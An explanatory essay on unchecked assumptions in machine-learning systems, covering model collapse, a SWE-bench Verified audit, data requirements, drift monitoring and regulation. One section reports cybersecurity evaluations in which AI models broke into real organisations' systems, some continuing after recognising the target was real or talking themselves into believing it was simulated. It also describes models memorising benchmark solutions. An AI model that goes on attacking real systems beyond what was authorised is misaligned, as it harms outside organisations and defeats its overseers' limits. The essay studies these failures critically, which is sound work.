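Suppose one in 100 sentences about falls mentions a carpet. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new sentences about falls. The chance that none of them mentions a carpet is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on the new sentences has no examples of carpets to learn from, and neither does any later model trained only on its output. Real training sets are much larger, but they also include things mentioned in far fewer than one in 100 sentences.

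Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers can add model-generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. In their experiments, replacing the original data in every round tended to lead to collapse, but adding to it avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs. They also proved that, for a simple kind of model, adding data keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow.

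A rough calculation shows why. If each round's data replace the previous round's, each round adds one unit of squared error, for a total of 10 after ten rounds. If the batches accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so it shifts the fit by about 1/i as much and adds about 1/i² units. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is 1.55 units after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

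Later work is less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a review, concludes that collapse typically appears within a few rounds if each round includes too little fresh real data. The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse, since an error can stay below a limit and still be higher than it would be with human text alone. Discarding the human text is dangerous, according to all the studies.

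Keeping the original data solves only the problem of lost information. A collection saved in early 2026 will still list PayPal's previous chief executive as the current one, so developers need new records even if model collapse never occurs.

### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers use a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, as a proxy for its ability to do a job. The best-known programming benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of each problem and has to change the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 with experienced engineers, three of whom reviewed each problem.

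By early 2026 the best score had risen by only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
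- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit covered a selection of hard problems, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If a model could solve none of the 82 without inside knowledge, it could fairly score at most 83.6%, not far above what the best models had reached.

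GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced that option. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, each of the three reproduced parts of some original solutions or descriptions, sometimes word for word.

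The questioning model had the answers and could have revealed them, though OpenAI used another model to check for this. Independent evidence also suggests memorization. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a study in which models identified the faulty file from the problem's description alone with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on other projects. Neither result shows how many points memory added to any model's score. Bad tests lower a score and remembered solutions raise it, so correcting for only one of these faults could make the score less accurate.

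### A simulation connected to the internet

An agent can also act on a false assumption about the computer it is using. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program that ran on old versions of Django, a toolkit for building websites. The project's files listed the versions, but the agent assumed a newer one without checking. It then searched for information about the newer version, which led it towards a method that did not suit the project.

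Much more serious cases became public in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it.

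In the terms used for the A320:

- REQ: the test harms no real organisation.
- SPEC: the model attacks what it can reach until it finds the hidden information.
- ASM: everything it can reach is part of the simulation.

Anthropic and Irregular both relied on the assumption without checking every route to the internet before the tests began. The models received it in their instructions but, unlike the A320's software, also received evidence against it. Anthropic describes three responses. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model broke in, then stopped when it found that its target was real.

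Mythos 5 concluded that the scene was staged partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The year was correct, but Mythos 5 never revisited its conclusion. A model whose training text ends before the current year can mistake an accurate clock for part of a staged scene.

Even a well-founded belief that a target is simulated may not justify attacking it. A model might start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its instructions are wrong and the target is real, then find a sign that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that the target is real rises to only about 5%. But if attacking a real company is 99 times as bad as needlessly abandoning a test, then under the threshold rule from the sepsis example, the model should stop whenever that chance is above 1%. Anthropic likewise judged that Mythos 5 was wrong to go as far as it did, whatever it believed about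 its surroundings.

The newest model behaved best, which fits the case for scale, but Anthropic warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The company was also describing its own models, and news coverage such as Fortune (2026) drew on its post. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has since promised continuous monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on the companies that supply test environments. The company also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems they were allowed to attack.

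## Up to 2026: Writing down, testing and monitoring the assumptions

The assumption behind Anthropic's tests is one of many that went unchecked. In interviews, people who build machine-learning systems have told researchers about assumptions that nobody wrote down or that nobody was responsible for checking.

### What builders of these systems report

In the best-known of these studies, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The practitioners worked on problems such as cancer detection and loan allocation. The study describes *data cascades*, in which a fault in the data causes further problems that may surface much later. According to *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, a set of notes on the study, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least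 one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a project. These are percentages of the people interviewed, so they don't show how many projects go wrong.

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. (A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while people are using it.) The paper sorts the difficulties they described into 17 themes. Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be or when a collection was complete. One had agreed to collect images "under varying weather conditions" and didn't know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. If the only requirement is that the images contain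 a road, whoever chooses them has to guess which kinds of road matter.

After a model is released, the assumptions behind it often exist only in people's heads. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 people from six organisations, including banks and online shops. In five of them, teams relied on colleagues' judgement to recognise a wrong output, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Teams in two discussions had turned some of this knowledge into automatic checks. One team knew that about 5% of its predictions should be positive, so a jump to 20% would set off an alarm. In the same discussion, a participant described a filter that had removed a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed.

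In six of the seven discussions, the main problem was faulty data processing, such as tables that had stopped updating. This counts somewhat against Kästner's view that wrong assumptions about the world are a more pressing problem than bugs. But teams may find processing faults more often because these faults are easier to detect than changes in customer behavior.

The number of things to check is growing. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, extends data quality to cover synthetic data, the grades one model gives another, and the context an agent reads. It cites earlier interviews with ten people who prepared datasets at one organisation. Quality was a priority there, but the interviewees had no shared definition of it.

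### Four ways to deal with a doubtful assumption

After writing down an assumption, a team can decide what to do about it. The fall-detecting watch can help only if the wearer has it on, but in the invented example from the first section, it was in a drawer during 15% of falls. The remedies in *Gathering Requirements* are of four kinds.

| Choice | For the watch | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
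| Use a better sensor | Add wall-mounted sensors that detect falls without the watch | The wearer falls outdoors |
| Change the specification | Ring the wearer's phone if the watch has not moved by 9 a.m. | The wearer takes the watch off later in the day |
| Weaken the requirement | Promise a call only for falls with the watch on | The same 15% of falls bring no help |
| Change the world | Have a carer fasten the watch every morning | The carer forgets |

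Weakening the requirement doesn't help anyone who falls, but families will know what the watch can't do and can arrange something else. The other choices reduce the 15%, but each has drawbacks and adds a new assumption. Wall sensors could also violate another of Kästner's example requirements, that running the system should cost less than $50 a month.

An assumption is easier to check if it contains a number, such as "wearers have the watch on for 95% of their waking hours", which a skin-contact sensor could measure. The team also has to measure the right thing, because a watch worn for 95% of waking hours could still miss many falls if people take it off to shower.

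Teams can write similar statements about training data. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) and proposed treating these *data requirements* as a separate class of requirements. For the watch, a data requirement might be that at least 500 of the recorded falls happened on carpet. Data requirements can conflict with privacy law. One interviewee expected a model to need about 20 of 100 recorded facts about each person but couldn't know in advance which 20, so he had to ask for consent to use all 100. His legal department then told him that collecting the 80 he didn't use was illegal.

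One way to find data requirements is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops in which two Siemens engineers and two researchers drew what they knew about a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce its airflow, so a model might learn to treat vibration as a sign of a cooling fault. But some mechanical faults shake the motor without affecting its cooling. The group concluded that the training data must include such cases and the model must not rely on vibration alone. The diagram also showed that a warm room heats the motor's surface, so the device also needs a sensor for room temperature. Heyn and colleagues present this as a vision for future work and have not tested whether it produces a better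 detector.

### The conditions a system is meant for

Most assumptions hold only within a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant for. For the watch, these might include a snug strap, a charged battery and a phone within range. Three interviewees in the 2023 study said uncertainty about this domain made it hard to specify training data. The study also lists the reverse problem, that the domain depends on the data available. A team with no pictures of snow may build a car that isn't meant for snow, even if its customers live in the mountains.

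Stating the conditions protects people only if something keeps the system within those conditions. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera system that needs images of a certain minimum brightness to identify objects. Developers can turn this requirement into a monitor that measures average brightness and raises an alarm if it falls too low.

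Other limits are harder to monitor because the system has no sensor for them. The watch can't directly detect that it is in a carpeted room, and the A320's software had no input showing that the landing was too fast for its rule about the struts. The team then needs to add a sensor, or someone outside the software has to enforce the limit.

### A search for failures in a simulator

Instead of waiting for someone to think of a dangerous condition, a program can search for one. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose a method called REAL in *From Failure to Alignment* and demonstrate it on a simulated car that has to brake for pedestrians. A learned detector finds pedestrians in the camera images and gives each detection a confidence score. A fixed rule then decides when to brake. The method works as follows:

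1. The team writes a grammar of possible scenarios, each made up of an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from the left in fog.
2. A search program generates scenarios and runs them in a driving simulator. It gives high scores to those that cause a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking, and uses them to breed new ones.
3. The team separates valid failures from spurious ones, which happen in conditions the system isn't meant for.
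4. It groups the valid failures by cause. Each cause is called an *obstacle*, a condition that prevents the system from meeting its requirement.
5. It changes the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirements, then runs the tests again.

In symbols, a failure is valid if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

Here θ is the list of settings for one scenario, D(θ) is the world with those settings, S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊭ means the requirement fails even though the car follows its specification. Φ is the team's test of whether the scenario is within the design domain.

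Bennaceur and colleagues treated a missed child in 50% fog as a valid failure, because a real car could easily encounter such weather, but they put extreme fog outside the domain. People have to choose this boundary, and a team under pressure could reduce its valid failures by calling more scenarios out of scope. That would make the car safer only if it then stayed off the road in those conditions.

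The original detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The main causes were pedestrians looking small in the image, poor contrast with the background, and fog. Bennaceur and colleagues then tried five repairs.

| Repair | Part changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
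| Retrain on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Data | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retrain on 50 labelled failures | Data | Almost no improvement |
| Start gentle braking at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85% | System | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| State limits for visibility, reaction time and confidence | Requirements | Clearer promises about when the car will brake |

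These are large improvements, but they don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the car needed coordinated changes at several levels. The 1,000 examples alone eliminated collisions in the scenarios tested in normal weather. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger detector's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

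Some of the failures may also come from the simulator. The original detector was trained on real photographs but tested on computer-generated children. The 1,000 examples used for retraining came from a dataset made with the same simulator, so retraining may have taught the detector what simulated children look like, which would help less on a real street.

The test of gentle braking had only 25 runs, and its two collisions are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Braking at lower confidence probably also makes the car slow down unnecessarily more often, as Uber feared its cars would, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that no drivers, pedestrians or practising engineers took part in the evaluation, and that they did not design it to show that REAL works better than another process.

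### What a monitor can detect

Testing before release can't catch changes that happen later, so developers also monitor systems in use. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes in the inputs, the predictions, and the link between inputs and outcomes. A monitor can detect changes in inputs and predictions straight away by comparing this week's data with data from an earlier period. It can also spot missing or impossible values, such as a customer age of 200.

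Such an alarm often leaves the cause unclear. The review gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave and receives an alert that visits from younger users have dropped. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the company can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, so the model needs retraining. Or a change in the record format may have damaged the data, which an engineer then needs to repair.

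False alarms also wear people down. One team in the focus groups responded by treating a shift as important only if several signals changed together, such as more missing values in an input and a change in the predictions. This reduces the number of alarms, but the team may overlook a real problem that affects only one signal. In a car, monitors also use computing power that the driving software needs. One engineer in the 2023 interviews added that using a monitor to double-check detections made the system reject some correct ones.

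### Errors that double while the inputs stay the same

All these checks can miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month to borrowers whose files are either strong or middling. The files record income and debts but not rent. Rents then rise, and many borrowers with middling files start to default.

| | Strong files | Middling files | All loans |
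|---|---|---|---|
| Loans per month, before and after | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Defaults the model predicts, before and after | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Defaults before rents rose | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Defaults after rents rose | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The mix of files and the predictions are the same as before, so a monitor that compares them with last year's detects no difference. But the number of defaults on the bank's loans has doubled. With the earlier figures of $200 earned on a repaid loan and $800 lost on a default, a month's middling loans used to earn $20,000 and now lose $16,000.

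The bank finds out only when borrowers default, and early results can make the problem look like an improvement. Suppose 30% of eventual defaults happen within three months. Three months after the change, the bank has recorded 24 defaults on the first 1,000 new loans. A typical month's loans from the year before had 12 defaults at the same age and 40 in the end. The fair comparison is with the 12, but a manager who compares 24 with 40 will think that borrowers have become more reliable. Even the fair comparison assumes that people still default at the same speed, and higher rents might make them default sooner.

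Fewer risky borrowers will default if the bank phones them and reschedules their payments, and this can also hide the change, as intensive care hid the danger to asthmatic patients. To deal with this, teams in two of the focus groups set aside a small *holdout* group, for whom the model makes predictions but the organisation takes no action. Other teams said that regulations or the risk of losses ruled this out.

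Holdouts are also slow. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a default rate of 8% from the predicted 4%, the bank would need to leave about 230 borrowers alone. At 50 borrowers a month, this would take five months, and the bank would then have to wait for the last of those loans to end.

Heyn and colleagues' diagram of the motor suggests a check that engineers can run before anyone knows which motors are faulty. If the engineers are right about the causes, a motor's vibrations should be unrelated to the temperature of the room. A monitor can test for a correlation between the two, and if one appears, an assumption behind the detector has failed. This method can reveal some hidden changes, but it wouldn't help the bank, because nothing in its borrowers' files has changed.

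### Tracing a shift to its cause

When a monitor finds a change, somebody has to work out where it came from. One participant in the focus groups described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing a fault to a change in how the company imported its data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic method in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*. A team maps what affects what, both inside the software and in the world outside, and a program uses the map to calculate how much each part contributed to a shift.

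A small example shows the principle. Suppose younger customers visit a website 10 times a week on average and older ones 4 times. The average across all customers falls from 7 visits to 4.6, while the share of younger customers falls from 50% to 30%. The change in age alone would lower the average to

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

It therefore explains 1.2 of the 2.4 missing visits. The other 1.2 need a different explanation, such as customers losing interest or software losing records.

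In general, the map splits the data into *mechanisms*, each of which gives the probability of one quantity given its direct causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

The program compares an earlier period with the current one. It replaces old mechanisms with new ones in different combinations and measures how much of the shift each replacement produces. The team first uses a map of the whole system to find which part is responsible and whom to contact. It then uses a more detailed map of that part, where it may find a stale table or a new setting. If the shift was already present in the incoming data and the team finds no internal fault, it uses a map of the outside world.

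The search can also fail to find the real cause, because the map may leave it out. If the map omits competitors' prices, a rival's sale will appear as an unexplained drop in visits. The map is itself a list of assumptions about causes, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the system it describes. The method also needs records that connect each decision to the data behind it, but teams in only two of the seven focus groups had even a diagram of how their data flowed. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps in experiments or in a running company.

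### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to write down their assumptions, in particular about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Providers must also look for gaps and possible biases in the data, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties will apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

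Under this rule, the developers of a model like Amsterdam's would have to state what "investigation-worthy" was supposed to measure. Critics could then challenge a specific claim. But a developer could write a plausible sentence about the label without finding out whether investigators applied it consistently, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how closely regulators examine the evidence behind such statements.

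Five of the ten people interviewed for Heyn and colleagues' 2023 study said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. One engineer explained that ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, sets an acceptable number of hardware faults per hour but prescribes only a development process for software. Another said that it didn't cover whether training data were representative. The interviews are several years old, so newer standards may have addressed some of these complaints.

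In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed checklist of 30 testable properties of a learned component. They have built it into MLTE, an open-source process and tool for testing and evaluation. Model developers and the people responsible for the whole system use the checklist to agree on what the model has to do. The developers then choose tests from a catalogue with at least one example for each property. The checklist responds to a weakness in ISO 25059, an international standard for the quality of AI systems, which mixes properties of a model with properties that only the whole system can have. For example, the developer of a fall-detection model for a watch can test how it responds to noisy readings, but not whether people will wear the watch.

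Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners what they currently test and received 128 answers. Accuracy and similar measures were the most common, at about 19%, while drift, a change in the data over time, came up only twice. The practitioners also agreed that the checklist was relevant, but this doesn't show that systems tested this way fail less often.

### Lists that can never be complete

A list of assumptions, like Smith's contract for a refrigerator, always leaves something out. Bennaceur and colleagues accept this and don't claim to find every failure. Their program searches only the settings someone has put into the grammar. They note that they would have to extend it to cover a dog running into the road or a pedestrian encountering a cyclist. The scenarios in their experiments would not have produced the Cruise crash, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path.

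An incomplete list of assumptions can still prevent failures that people already know about, and several of the systems described so far failed in ways that somebody had foreseen. Uber's operators expected jaywalkers, and Google's researchers had warned about flu searches by worried healthy people. If someone at Uber had written "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" next to the code that relied on it, an operator could have corrected it from experience. The benefit depends on what share of failures known hazards cause and what share of those the checks catch. For example, if known hazards cause 60% of a system's failures and checks catch half of those, failures fall by 30%, even if the causes of the rest remain unknown. The interview studies don't measure either share.

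Writing an assumption down can also make it look settled, as the statement about internet access did in Anthropic's tests. Each assumption on a list needs a check, a responsible person, and a plan for what to do if it proves false.

There is little evidence that these methods reduce harm. Cases such as Waymo's discovery of its school-bus fault and Amsterdam's pilot show that checks can work. But both organisations had unusually good data, and neither case shows what would have happened with less careful checking. The interview studies describe the problem, REAL has results from only one simulated car, and the causal maps are still a proposal.

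Bennaceur and colleagues say that stronger claims for their method would require controlled comparisons, with repeated runs, a fixed amount of testing and the same safety measures for each approach. A maker of fall-detecting watches could run such a comparison by giving several teams the same data and budget and asking half of them, chosen at random, to keep and check a written list of assumptions. Independent staff could then count the falls after which no help came in the homes using each team's watch. The company would need many teams to separate the effect of the lists from differences in skill, which would make the trial expensive.
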